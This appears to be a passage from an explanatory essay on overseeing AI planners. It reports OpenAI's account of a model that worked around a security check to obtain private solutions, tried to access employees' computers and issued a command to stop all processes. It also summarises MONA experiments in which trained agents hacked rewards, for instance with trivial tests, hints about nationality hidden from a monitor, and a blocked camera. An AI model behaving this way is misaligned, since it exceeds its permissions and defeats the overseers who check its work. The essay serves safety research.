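The waiting planner is a worst case, and a reviewer may think it much less likely than 10%. But even a small probability can matter if the decisive step could do enormous harm.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's account of its model's unapproved GitHub post also includes a run in which each step could look acceptable but the combined result was not. During limited internal use, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked an attempt, the model worked around the check in several steps. It disclosed the workaround as it went, both to the user and in its recorded reasoning.

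This looks more like a gate-optimiser than a waiting planner, since the model got past a control to pursue its assigned task and did not hide what it was doing. Someone who read the whole run could have seen what the steps were for, but a system that approved actions one at a time could easily miss it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this one. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

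OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no detection rates. The replays did not always unfold as the original runs had, and they resembled the failures that had guided the design of the safeguards. The low severity ratings also deserve some caution, because two of the missed cases were near misses. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computers, but failed. In the other, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

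Long sequences are also a problem for staged review. A planner could begin a sequence in one approved stage and finish it two stages later. A monitor that reviews each stage in isolation might see only harmless fragments, so it needs access to the record of the whole plan.

### When outcomes become rewards

A reviewer uses outcomes to judge whether a plan is working. A developer may want to use the same outcomes to train the planner through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Doing so makes the outcomes weaker evidence, because training favours anything that raises the reward, including tricks the reviewer would reject (known as reward hacking).

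Some reward hacking takes several steps, with an early action that makes a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method that removes the incentive for this kind of hacking. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), is meant to help even when the overseer cannot recognise the hacking.

At step i, an agent in situation sᵢ chooses an action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later:

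r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here E means the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an approval score:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an approval score, which an overseer sets by judging, without seeing the action's consequences, how much it will help with the rest of the task. If training used only immediate rewards, the agent would have no reason to do groundwork that helps only later. The approval score rewards groundwork, but only when the overseer can see in advance why it is useful.

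Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the tests are thorough, the overseer gives them 1.0, and the program later gets 0.6 for passing most of them. If the tests are trivial, they get only 0.7, but the program then gets 1.0. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.7, against 1.6 for the thorough ones. MONA favours the thorough tests because it trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests.

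Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a formal model of these incentives, a MONA agent gains by influencing its current situation, reward and approval, but not by influencing later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### How MONA performed

One of the experiments closely resembled this example. The model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small program and then the program itself. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was cheating. When a task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate tests not used in training. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on the separate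 tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

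The ordinarily trained agent exceeded that limit. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so a monitor almost never found a mention of it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its results. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still concealed nationality. They suspect the model's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

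The experiments on longer tasks used a simple grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out always blocking the camera.

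A further experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders in a series of auctions to collude, but the bidders ended up competing, just as they did under MONA.

The overseer has to base approval on their own judgement, not on the outcome. In one version of the loan task, a separate, unchanging model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result determined the approval score. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints influenced the other model's decision. An overseer who runs the whole plan and then approves whatever worked would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

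### What MONA gives up

Under MONA, an agent will struggle to learn a good strategy that its overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. In a 2016 match, it made a move that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score.

The loss depends on the quality of the approval. MONA provably finds the best possible strategy if the approval scores are perfect. If the scores reflect how well an expert would do from each new situation, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid world, even fairly inaccurate approval could work, but the agent then had to consider rewards from more future steps, which increases the risk of cheating.

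MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It also cannot guarantee that an agent won't accidentally find a trick that spans several steps. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try more monitoring first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens in the same grid world when a trained model supplies the approval. In data released by the original team, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with perfect approval. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

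That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the whole task may also be unable to cheat. Heath, an independent researcher, trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the failures to too little training. The approval model had also learned to predict cheating, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer does not need to recognise it.

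### Training on gate decisions

If a developer rewards a planner whenever a gate ends in "continue", training will push even an honest planner to become a gate-optimiser. The planner could also learn to prepare for later gates, for example by proposing an early stage that replaces the software the records office uses to count errors. The replacement could look reasonable, and it would make every later gate easier to pass.

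MONA suggests a way to separate the two uses of outcomes. The reviewer scores each proposed stage before the agent carries it out, and the developer trains the planner on that score. The reviewer does not change the score after seeing the results, but does use them to decide what to approve next. The outcome of the third stage can therefore affect the score for the fourth. The developer must not use the fourth stage's score to reward the planner's actions in the third, or the planner will again gain by shaping what the reviewer sees.

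The developer could also reward the immediate result of each stage. The planner would learn more, but it would have an incentive to cheat within the stage. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and the same advice would apply to stages. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so it is uncertain how well the method would work over a long project.

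Choosing between planners can have the same effect as training them. If a company tries twenty planners and keeps the one that passes the most gates, it favours planners that optimise for passing gates, even if it never trained any of them on gate results. The company should therefore keep some checks out of both training and selection.

Training on past failures can still be worthwhile. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. But to tell a safer model from one that has only learned the tests, a developer needs evidence that was not used in training.
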